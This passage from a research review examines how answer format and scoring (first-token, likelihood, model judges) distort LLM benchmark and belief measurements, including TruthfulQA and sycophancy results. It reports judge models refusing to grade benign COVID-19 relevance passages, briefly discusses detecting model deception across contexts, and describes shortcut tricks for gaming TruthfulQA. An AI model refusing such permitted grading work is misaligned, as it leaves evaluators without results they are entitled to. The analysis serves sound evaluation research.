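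On ARC Challenge, the likelihood-scored accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, ranged from 0.25 (chance level) to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With judged scoring, its accuracy averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so Gemma-2 was answering well even under the templates where its likelihood-scored accuracy was at chance. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, as the mean rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

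Two further results suggest that the scoring method caused the problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. A scorer therefore doesn't have to be a language model, as long as it recognizes the same answer in different forms. Judged scoring also reduced the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores from 0.14 to 0.02. Because Llama-2-7B-Chat is an older model, the improvement can't be explained by newer models no longer having the problem.

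### Why the first token misleads

The wording of the templates is a likely explanation. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask the model to put its choice inside a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies will begin with "I", so a scorer that looks for the option immediately after the prompt won't find it there.

Instruction-tuned models also add unrequested openings, such as a preamble or a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that the first-token answer on MMLU often differed from the written answer, even though the models were told to reply with only a single letter. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 35.3% for the 13-billion version and 13.2% for the 70-billion version. The rates for three Mistral models were between 9.0% and 15.1%. On opinion questions, refusals explained much of the mismatch, but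 a considerable part was unrelated to safety.

Similar accuracies can hide these disagreements. Mixtral-8x7B scored 66.3% by its written answers and 65.9% by its first tokens, although the two readings differed on 9.0% of the questions. The differences nearly canceled out in the total, but that doesn't help a tester who wants to know how the model answered a particular question.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options ten times and measured how much each model's answers varied. The written answers were usually steadier than the first-token choices, as this view predicts. The exception was Mixtral, whose written answers varied more than its first-token choices under every instruction tested.

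A first token can mislead even when it is a valid option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token scorer records as answer A. Starting each reply with a fixed phrase that led straight to the letter raised Gemma-2's first-token accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%. Asking for the right format in the prompt had already raised it to 70.2%. Most of the model's apparent ignorance therefore came from taking its first token as its answer. The effect varied widely between models, and the fixed phrase added only 0.2 points for Qwen-2-7B.

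More recent models can fail in the same way. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note summarizing a passage and a multiple-choice question about that passage. The models had to predict how many of 100 readers would answer correctly from the note alone, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and three Qwen3 models nearly always followed that instruction first. One full reply was "A", with "50" on the next line.

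The scorer used only the probabilities for the first token, where the five permitted numbers together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. It rescaled their probabilities to sum to 100% and reported a forecast from them. Across the three models, these forecasts predicted which readers would be right with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.62, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

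In another of their tests, the tiny leftover probabilities were informative. A widely used software library estimates a model's confidence in its own answer from the probability of the token "True". On trivia questions, the three models were about to write an option label instead, and "True" and "False" together usually had less than one ten-millionth of the probability. The library's score had an AUROC of 0.47. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised it to 0.86. A low probability on the permitted answers is a sign that the score may be meaningless, but the only way to find out is to compare the score with what it is supposed to predict. This result also supports the optimistic view of normalization, since rescaling was enough to repair the score.

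Models now follow format instructions more reliably. *ABCD* found that about 98% of replies from most of the models it tested had the intended form. That should make pattern matching less error-prone. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that replies with the right form often still failed to match, many of them because they were too wordy.

### How consistent the answers are

The evidence so far shows that scoring exaggerates the inconsistency. To measure the remaining inconsistency, Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The replies were either all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions across the six benchmarks, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The table compares the three multiple-choice benchmarks. The correlations are for the same four open models, and the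 last column is for Gemma-2 alone.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, likelihood scoring | Rank correlation, judged scoring | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take the human marks as further support for their view, but the marks support it well only on easy questions and much less well on hard ones. Even on ARC Challenge, where Gemma-2's total accuracy hardly changed, changing the template changed whether its answer was correct on 7 of the 50 questions, so the gains and losses must have largely canceled out. Ordinary random sampling did not cause these changes, because the models always wrote their most probable next token. The marks also don't record changes from one wrong answer to another, which would matter in a test of what a model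 believes.

However, agreement under all 12 templates is a strict requirement. If a model had an independent 5% chance of departing from its usual result on each template, only 0.95¹² = 54% of the questions would pass. Real departures probably cluster on questions where the model is nearly undecided. The correlation of 0.50 also needs care, because with four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. Models with nearly equal scores can change places after very small changes in accuracy.

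A few changed answers in a hundred have little effect on an accuracy score. They matter more in a test that counts any difference between two replies to the same question as a lie, because some of those differences would have occurred without any incentive to lie.

The six benchmarks cover school and graduate science, mathematics, stories and short factual questions, but none tests alignment. Every multiple-choice template lists the options, so the study cannot show whether removing them would change a model's answer, which is the question when multiple-choice and open-ended safety scores disagree.

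### The judge is also a model

Judged scoring depends on the judge's reliability, and model judges do well on questions with a reference answer. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge's agreement with the students (Cohen's kappa) was 0.92 overall and 0.98 on both ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond. It was only 0.67 on free-form answers about stories, but the students agreed with each other hardly any better on those. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC Challenge.

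A judge has a harder task when it must assess a text without a reference answer. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each item under two instructions that differed only in wording. One judge prompt asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and its partner asked "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes-or-no answer. Because a judge may also contradict itself when nothing changes, they repeated the same instruction and calculated

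cost of rewording = agreement on identical prompts − agreement on reworded prompts

Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave the same verdict on factual statements 100% of the time when the prompt was identical and 95.6% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 4.4 points. Among judges whose repeat verdicts were stable enough, the average drop was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages and 18.1 for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the drops for factual accuracy and coherence clearly exceeded 2 points, which the team had set as the smallest difference of practical importance.

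Much of the loss for coherence came from the rating scale. It shrank to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five ratings to high and low. Yes-or-no verdicts are therefore steadier, though they may also hide a drop in a judge's confidence that is too small to change its verdict. The factual statements came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, so the 5.7-point result is directly relevant to truthfulness tests that use a judge without a reference answer.

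These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, who varied the prompt given to the tested model and kept the judge's instructions almost constant. But a judge with a constant error can produce very steady scores. The human marks make a large error unlikely for exam questions, but we can't assume the same for judgments about honesty or harm. JudgeSense had to correct an error of this kind, because an earlier version, since withdrawn, always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect.

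Models used as judges sometimes refuse to give a verdict. On the relevance task, whose passages concern COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that the program could not interpret. Software that counted both refusals and uninterpretable replies as format failures would report a failure rate of 41.7%, even though more than half of those failures were refusals. Dropping them is no better, because the missing verdicts are likely to concern the most sensitive material. Depending on what those verdicts would have been, Sonnet's agreement across the two wordings could be anywhere from 49% to 75%.

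The order of the candidate responses can matter as much as the wording of the instruction. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference verdict on 60–69% of pairs when swapping the two responses did not change their choice, but on only 47–51%, about the level of chance, when it did. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare each pair of responses 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. This figure reflects both random variation and order effects, since the order varied between trials, and it is a poor estimate for easier comparisons because the pairs were deliberately close in quality. More accurate judges help, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even they sometimes changed their verdicts when the order changed.

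Language models that judge safety can respond to style instead of content. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of a reply and changed nothing else, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology as safer. The effect was much smaller in realistic comparisons between two models, where adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by 15 points with the same judge. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting replies as stories had almost no effect on human judgments but raised one safety judge's miss rate on unsafe replies by 24 points. These judges are now old, but a newer study, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), still found that judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of the safety policy as to changes in what it required.

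First-token scoring can also occur when a judge model grades the answers. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, a testing program, quote a lettered question and then take the first "A" or "B" in the judge's reply as the verdict. If the judge begins by answering the quoted question, that answer could be recorded as a grade.

### What better reading cannot repair

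Even a perfect judge would solve only part of the problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes changes in the labels caused by rewording the judge's prompt, which are changes in the measuring instrument, from changes in the results caused by rewording the tested model's prompt. The latter are changes in the model's behavior, so improving the judge will not remove them.

In the seasons example, a perfect judge would correctly report that the model favors the tilt of the axis when it answers in sentences and the misconception when it answers with a bare letter. Judged scoring removes the wording term, P(wording | meaning, layout), but leaves P(meaning | layout), which still depends on the layout the tester chose.

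Combining the layouts does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on how they are weighted. Weighting them by how often the model uses each one gives the correct meaning the earlier 70%. Weighting them equally gives it 50%, the average of 75% in sentences and 25% in letters. The 70% figure describes what users would usually see, but that doesn't make it the model's belief, and careful reading can't show which weights to use.

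## The view that no format-free belief stands behind the answers

On this view, the answer format helps determine what a model takes to be true, so testers shouldn't expect to find a belief that is independent of format. There may therefore be no correct way to weight a model's multiple-choice answers against its full-sentence answers. A weighted average of the two describes the model's behavior, but it need not match anything the model believes, just as the average of two people's opinions need not be an opinion that either of them holds.

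The modest form of the claim, that token probabilities are not degrees of belief, has good support. The radical form, that nothing in the model functions as a belief across formats, is much harder to establish, because a model can fail a test of belief for reasons unrelated to belief.

### What a belief would have to do

Philosophers have tried to state what an internal state of a model must be like to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions:

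- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the state respects logic, and it stays the same when a sentence is rephrased without a change of meaning.
- Uniformity: one method of reading the state works across subjects.
- Use: the model draws on the state to produce its output, in the way that a believer acts on a belief.

Format effects threaten coherence most directly. Herrmann and Levinstein say we would not know what a model believed if it gave very different verdicts on "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that isolated "beliefs" that fail to cohere with one another are not really beliefs. By that standard, a model whose answer changes with the layout has something less than a belief, rather than a full belief that the layout conceals.

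How much less is an empirical matter. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that people are not perfectly coherent either but are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. They leave open whether any state in a language model meets the conditions. If none does, they think describing models as having beliefs would not help much.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) go further in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, concluding that it makes little sense to speak literally of a model's own beliefs. A base model continues text, so after a prompt that introduces a helpful assistant, it writes what such a character would plausibly write. A different prompt produces a different character, and there is no "true authentic voice" behind them all. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France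 as champions, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed that.

They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a model may have no settled view of the seasons until a particular prompt calls for an answer.

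Many facts don't behave like the secret object, though. Shanahan and colleagues expect regenerated answers to vary widely in meaning when a model is making things up, and to vary little when it has wrong information stored in its weights. So the meaning of an answer can be stable within one context. To expose deception, they suggest asking the same question in different contexts, because a deceiver adapts its story to what each listener knows. That test works only if an honest model's answers would stay the same across contexts, and a model that merely reacts to layout could fail it without being deceptive.

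Their account concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects it. Most honesty tests use a fine-tuned assistant, which plays one character far more steadily than a base model does. A tester can use that character's default belief as a working definition of the model's belief, without deciding whether the model has an inner voice.

### What token probabilities measure

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the best case for the modest form. Their paper, which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted as a position paper in 2026, starts from a biased coin. Suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time, and that people writing about coins mention heads 75% of the time. The ideal output then depends on the task:

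| Task | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Continue a text about a coin toss | "heads" with a probability of 75% |
| Predict the next toss as accurately as possible | "heads" with a probability of 100% |
| Report the chance of heads | the text "60%" |

The 100% may look like overconfidence, but it follows from the goal. A model that predicts heads with probability q will be right with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

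If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that predicts heads at the same rate will be right 52% of the time. It can raise its accuracy to 60% by always predicting heads. A model can therefore put all its probability on answering "heads" while representing the chance of heads as 60%.

Different stages of training push models toward different rows of the table. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text. Later reward-based training scores single replies, which favors putting all the probability on the best one, although a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model limits this. When an instruction-tuned model's token probabilities exceed its accuracy, researchers usually treat the gap as a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend call that reading a "category error", because the two numbers were never supposed to match. Their account fits the loss of calibration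 that Nakkiran and colleagues found after instruction training.

Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer doesn't solve this problem. The total is a better estimate of how often the model will assert the answer, but that frequency may still differ from the model's degree of belief. Some replies are also hard to classify. Wagner and Abend ask how to count "probably heads", which is neither a plain assertion of heads nor a different answer.

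Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model state the probability in its reply. A model that aims at accuracy then has a reason to say 60%. The conference abstract, *Position*, calls this the only theoretically sound method, while the full paper also allows a separately trained estimator. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated but regard this as a weakness of current models that better training can fix.

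None of this shows that models lack beliefs. In Wagner and Abend's formal framework, a speaker has a belief about the coin and chooses what to say in light of a goal, so the same belief can produce very different token probabilities under different prompts. That supports the modest claim but weakens the radical one, because a change in probabilities is no longer good evidence of a change in belief.

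These quantities can differ greatly even for a fair die. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared two measurements of the same models in more than 500 settings. For the "stated answer", they asked a multiple-choice question about the chance of a given result. For the "revealed belief", they described a fair die, ended the text with "The die lands on face", and measured the probability of each number as the next token.

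With a single fair die, the stated answers were nearly always right, but the completions usually favored the first face. Across 11 base models, the largest error on any face averaged 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When the text also mentioned an earlier roll and said that it did not affect the next one, the error grew in every model, to between 13 and 41 points. The preference also depended on the labels. When the text said that "Left" and "Right" were equally likely, Llama-3-70B strongly favored "Left", and listing "Right" first did not produce an equally strong preference for "Right".

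Mondal and colleagues say that the completions reflect the model's exact beliefs. Wagner and Abend's distinction suggests a simpler reading: the completions are estimates of how a text would continue. People who write about dice may well mention a 1 more often than a 4. On that reading, the mismatch shows that the model is doing two different tasks, which it can do without contradicting itself about dice.

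The stated answers aren't a reliable guide to belief either. When the text said that a roll was even and greater than two, ten of the 11 models stated a wrong answer with at least 95% probability. In those ten models' completions, each face's probability was within 36 percentage points of the true value, and for most of the models the largest error was 12 points or less. If anything in these models represented what the clues implied, the completions reflected it better than the stated answers did. However, Mondal and colleagues read the stated answers from next-token probabilities over listed options, so letter preferences and unexpected openings may explain some of the failures.

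### Whether a fact survives new contexts and wordings

A tester might look for a model's real beliefs by keeping only the facts it gets right every time. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they showed the model fabricated answers from other AI agents before it answered, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

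In this experiment all the other agents confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer, though the paper's abstract calls such interference mild. A person with a real belief might also give way to such testimony. Its layout seems to have mattered little. In a related test with five wrong agents and one right one, moving the right one through all six positions hardly changed the accuracy. The collapse therefore shows that an answer can be perfectly consistent under one prompt without being robust, but it isn't evidence that format creates the belief.

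Xu and colleagues propose a better measure of robustness, which also checks related facts. The Neighbor-Consistency Belief score of a fact is

NCB = P(right on the fact) × [Π P(right on neighbor i)]^(1/m)

where m is the number of related questions. If a model always gets the fact right and gets two neighbors right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In one case, a model always said that a certain railroad began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine. Asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no.

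The score predicted which facts models would keep answering correctly under simulated peer pressure. Four models lost between 22.6% and 28.8% of their accuracy on the 35% of facts with the lowest scores, and between 11.3% and 18.7% on the 35% with the highest. This is some evidence that models have belief-like coherence and that it varies from fact to fact. But the neighbor questions are all yes-or-no or multiple-choice, while the main question is open-ended. A model that habitually answers "no" would get a low score on some facts it knows, so the score reflects format as well as coherence.

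A more direct test changes only how a statement is written and checks for a difference inside the model between true and false statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran this test on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four data sets: simple true-or-false statements, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. For the last three, they joined each question to one candidate answer to form a true or false statement.

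They then altered the text in ways meant to preserve its meaning. They added typos, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth.

Haller and colleagues used three methods to test whether the models still separated true statements from false ones. Two were probes on the activations at the last token, one linear and one a small neural network. In the third, P(True), the model is prompted to choose whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the probabilities of the two letters are compared. They trained new probes on each altered version of the data, so a low probe score can't simply mean that the probe failed to transfer from ordinary text.

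They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)]

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For an OLMo model, whose training data are public, versions with higher perplexity also contained fewer phrases common in those data.

On the simple statements in their original form, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as the text became less familiar. Haller and colleagues summarized the fall as the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity, so a more negative number means a faster loss. These are some of the slopes for the neural-network probe:

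| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in an ordinary test, the AUROC started higher than on the full set but fell about as fast. For the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set. A correct answer in the standard format is therefore weak evidence that the model would recognize the same fact in another form.

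The differences between models are harder to interpret. A flat line can mean that the model's knowledge is robust, or that the probe's AUROC was low to begin with. Llama 3.2 1B started at an AUROC of only 0.59 on the simple statements, so Haller and colleagues left it out of their comparison of model sizes. The linear probe's slope for the Gemma models was exactly zero on several data sets, with no measurable error, which looks more like a probe that learned nothing than like perfect robustness. Comparisons across model sizes may also mislead, because the same loss of AUROC gives a steeper line if a larger model assigns the altered text a higher probability.

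### Unstable belief or poor instrument

An obvious objection to Haller and colleagues is that a model may have trouble reading odd text. Someone who can't make out a badly misspelled sentence about Paris still believes that Paris is in France. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural, and say that more natural paraphrases are hard to produce automatically. The MMLU topics with the steepest losses, including professional medicine and high school history, had unusually long questions that also received the most stray punctuation, which is consistent with trouble reading.

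The probes may also have missed some of the knowledge. The team chose each model's best layer using the original text and kept that layer for the altered versions. The probes used only the last token, and a new word order changes which word comes last. Information about truth could have moved to another layer or position without disappearing.

Translation is the hardest case for this reply to explain. It barely raised the perplexity, so the French and Spanish text was not unusual for the models, yet it reduced the AUROC sharply. Errors in the machine translation could account for part of the drop. Otherwise, the drop suggests that what these models represent as true depends partly on the language of the statement.

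The results for negation suggest the opposite. Negation left the AUROC of both activation probes unchanged but lowered that of P(True), so the activations still contained the information, but the question with lettered options failed to elicit it. Earlier, Herrmann and Levinstein found that other researchers' probes were over 80% accurate on simple facts but 40% to 60% accurate when negated sentences were included. Haller and colleagues attribute such failures to the trained probe, since a new probe could still separate true from false. In terms of the four conditions, the model may represent truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, but not uniformly.

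Human beliefs also vary with wording, so some variation can't rule out belief in models, and there is no agreed threshold for how much variation would. A tester can still look for results that favor one explanation over the other, and the seasons example shows what those results would be.

The tester should first check that the model understands the question in both layouts (for instance, by having it restate the question in its own words), then remove known faults in the measurement by swapping the letters and judging full replies. If the model now favors the tilt in both layouts, it had a stable belief that the original scoring failed to detect. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, asking Qwen3 to reconsider similarly cut its loss of accuracy on low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%, so many of the wrong answers did not reflect a lasting change.

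If the disagreement remains, the tester can ask about the consequences of each belief in both layouts. Someone who consistently believed that distance from the Sun causes the seasons would expect Britain and Australia to have summer at the same time. Many people hold this misconception yet know that the two countries have opposite seasons, so one such question is weak evidence. But if the model's lettered answers fit the misconception across many consequences while its sentence answers fit the correct explanation, the tilt of Earth's axis, that would be good evidence of two beliefs, each tied to a layout.

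The most decisive evidence would come from testing the condition of use, which researchers can do by altering the internal state that seems to mark a statement as true and seeing what changes. If altering the state found in one layout also changes the answers in the other, both layouts draw on a single belief. If each layout has its own state, which affects only the answers in that layout, the radical view is right about that fact. Haller and colleagues measured whether true and false statements could be separated but did not alter the activations, so their results don't show which is the case.

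Whether a model has a format-free belief may well differ from fact to fact. Xu and colleagues found that facts with high consistency scores tended to be well known, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for facts with low scores. A model could have a stable belief about the capital of France but none about the origin of a small railroad in Maine.

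## Do truthfulness and sycophancy scores survive a change of format?

A model's answer to one question can change with the layout, but a benchmark averages over many questions, so some of those changes may cancel out. TruthfulQA, the standard test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, is useful for checking this because researchers have put its questions to models in several formats. They have also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment, with and without listed answers.

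*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. In the main version, a model writes a full-sentence answer and a person judges whether it asserts anything false. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score without answering any questions. The paper therefore also records whether each answer is informative.

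The best model in Lin and colleagues' main experiments, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so most of its truthful answers were uninformative. Larger models were generally less truthful in both written answers and multiple choice, and Lin and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the trend was not an artifact of human judging. The trend no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones.

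### How the listed answers affect the score

The original multiple-choice versions use likelihood scoring and show the model only the question. As *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines them, MC1 lists one true answer among several false ones and checks whether the true one is the most probable, while MC2 can list several true answers and measures their share of the total:

MC2 = Σ P(listed true answers) / Σ P(all listed answers)

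MC2 depends on how many wordings of each answer the test lists. In the seasons example, each wording of the correct answer has a probability of 0.14, and the misconception has 0.28. If the test lists one correct wording and the misconception, MC2 is 0.14/0.42 = 0.33. If it lists three correct wordings and the misconception, MC2 is 0.42/0.70 = 0.60. The same model therefore seems to favor the misconception with the first list and the truth with the second. Extra wordings would not raise its MC1 score, because each correct wording is less probable than the misconception.

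In the real data, the number of listed answers ranges from 3 to 25 per question, with an average of 3.47 true and 4.12 false, according to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). On a question with that average mix, a model that gave every listed answer the same probability would score about 46% on MC2. The same model would score higher or lower on a question with a different proportion of true answers, so an MC2 of 50% means different things on different questions.

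Many testers now show the model all the options. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists them with letters and checks which one the model picks. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) shows four lettered options and uses first-token scoring. Papers report all of these results as TruthfulQA scores, although the results measure different things.

### The odd one out

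Showing the options together lets a test-taker eliminate some without knowing the answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, pointed out that many of the false answers paraphrase one another. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three of the four options mention drugs, and the fourth is the loss of childhood innocence. Since only one option can be right, a test-taker who has never heard the song can rule out the two that mean the same thing and guess that the odd one out is correct.

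The paraphrases were meant to help judges recognize the many ways a model might word an answer. They cause no problems in the original MC1, where the model never sees the options side by side.

On 256 of the questions, random guessing would get 22.4% right, and always choosing the odd one out would get 73%. Turner estimated that combining this trick with eliminating any option that implies another could reach 79.6% without using the question, though a labeling mistake may have made that figure slightly too high. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply both tricks reached 66.6%.

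In response, Evans and colleagues released a binary version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. They chose the false answer to express the misconception and to resemble the true answer in format and length. If the additional options in the old version had helped models identify the true answer, capable models should have scored higher on that version. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new one, which they took as evidence that models had made little use of the shortcut.

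That inference is weaker than it looks, because guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and only about 22% of the time in the older version. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It will score 80% on the binary version and 69% on the older one. Then suppose it uses the odd-one-out trick on half of the questions it doesn't know, with Turner's 73% success rate. The trick inflates its score on the older version by 10 points, to 79%, which is still below its 80% on the binary version.

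With these figures, a model would have to use the shortcut on about 55% of the questions it doesn't know before the older version became easier, so the comparison rules out heavy use of the shortcut but not moderate use. The evidence is stronger for models that hold the misconceptions, because they would score below 50% on the binary questions they answer without the shortcut.

A fairer comparison would correct both scores for guessing:

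corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the example, the binary score of 80% and the older score of 69% both become 60%. The inflated 79% becomes 73%, so the shortcut would be detectable.

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) provides some independent support for this conclusion. It tested 12 models on 820 questions designed to detect reliance on shortcuts in the options, and found that the models did not rely on these shortcuts when the question was also visible. However, the questions tested common sense rather than misconceptions, and newer models may behave differently.

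The binary version also has shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Some of that success may come from real knowledge, because a sentence such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" can be judged without the question.

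Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a classifier whose only inputs were six features of an answer's form, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negations. It still separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. According to the study's companion page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Part of this gap is expected in a test about misconceptions, where "no" is often the right answer. The true answers are also slightly longer, which would tend to lower their probability under MC1 but makes them easier to identify when a model is given both answers.

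Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to this pattern, leaving 476 of the original 790. The AUROC of their classifier fell from 0.715 to 0.528, while the ranking of 14 open models stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.915). The cues seem to have had little effect on the ranking, although it would also have stayed similar if all the models used them to a similar degree.

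Training on the original pairs is riskier. The team had a language model generate 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the features typical of true ones, then checked the pairs by hand. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full original set got only 26.7% of the new pairs right, far below chance, so it had learned the form of true answers. Training on the cleaned set raised its accuracy to 45.0%.

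### The same items with and without options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026; revised October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on format. It tested five models on 220 items, each in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each model answered every version once in a single call and once in a set-up where three calls saw the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. This produced 4,400 records (220 × 5 × 2 × 2). The models were the February 2026 versions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, which newer models have since overtaken.

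The items came from five tests. BBQ measures social bias with questions about people from different groups, and for many of them the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The factual recall items are about AI itself, such as whether the model uses a certain mechanism. In the table, a higher score means more truthful, less sycophantic, less biased or more accurate answers.

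| Test | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Combining several calls barely changed the totals within either format, so the differences in the table are mainly between the two formats.

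The TruthfulQA result is fragile because it rests on only 30 questions. The difference amounts to 17 of 300 replies, and two questions could produce it if every model's result changed on both. The study gives a 95% interval of −16 to +15 points for the difference on the ten factual recall items. If TruthfulQA items vary about as much, the margin for 30 of them would be roughly 9 points either way, so the interval would include zero. Gringras suggests that open-ended questions may be easier because they don't show the model the misconception, but the experiment didn't test this. Evasive replies could also have contributed if the judge followed the original rule that "no comment" counts as truthful.

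On MMLU, all five models scored 7 to 11 points higher with answer options than without them. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, and a lucky guess can succeed with only four choices. Some of the open-ended questions were also incomplete because they referred to the missing options. When Gringras left out three such items, the multiple-choice advantage in single calls fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points. Chandak and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B was much more accurate on multiple choice than in its written answers.

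Sycophancy showed the largest difference, and it varied greatly between models.

| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |
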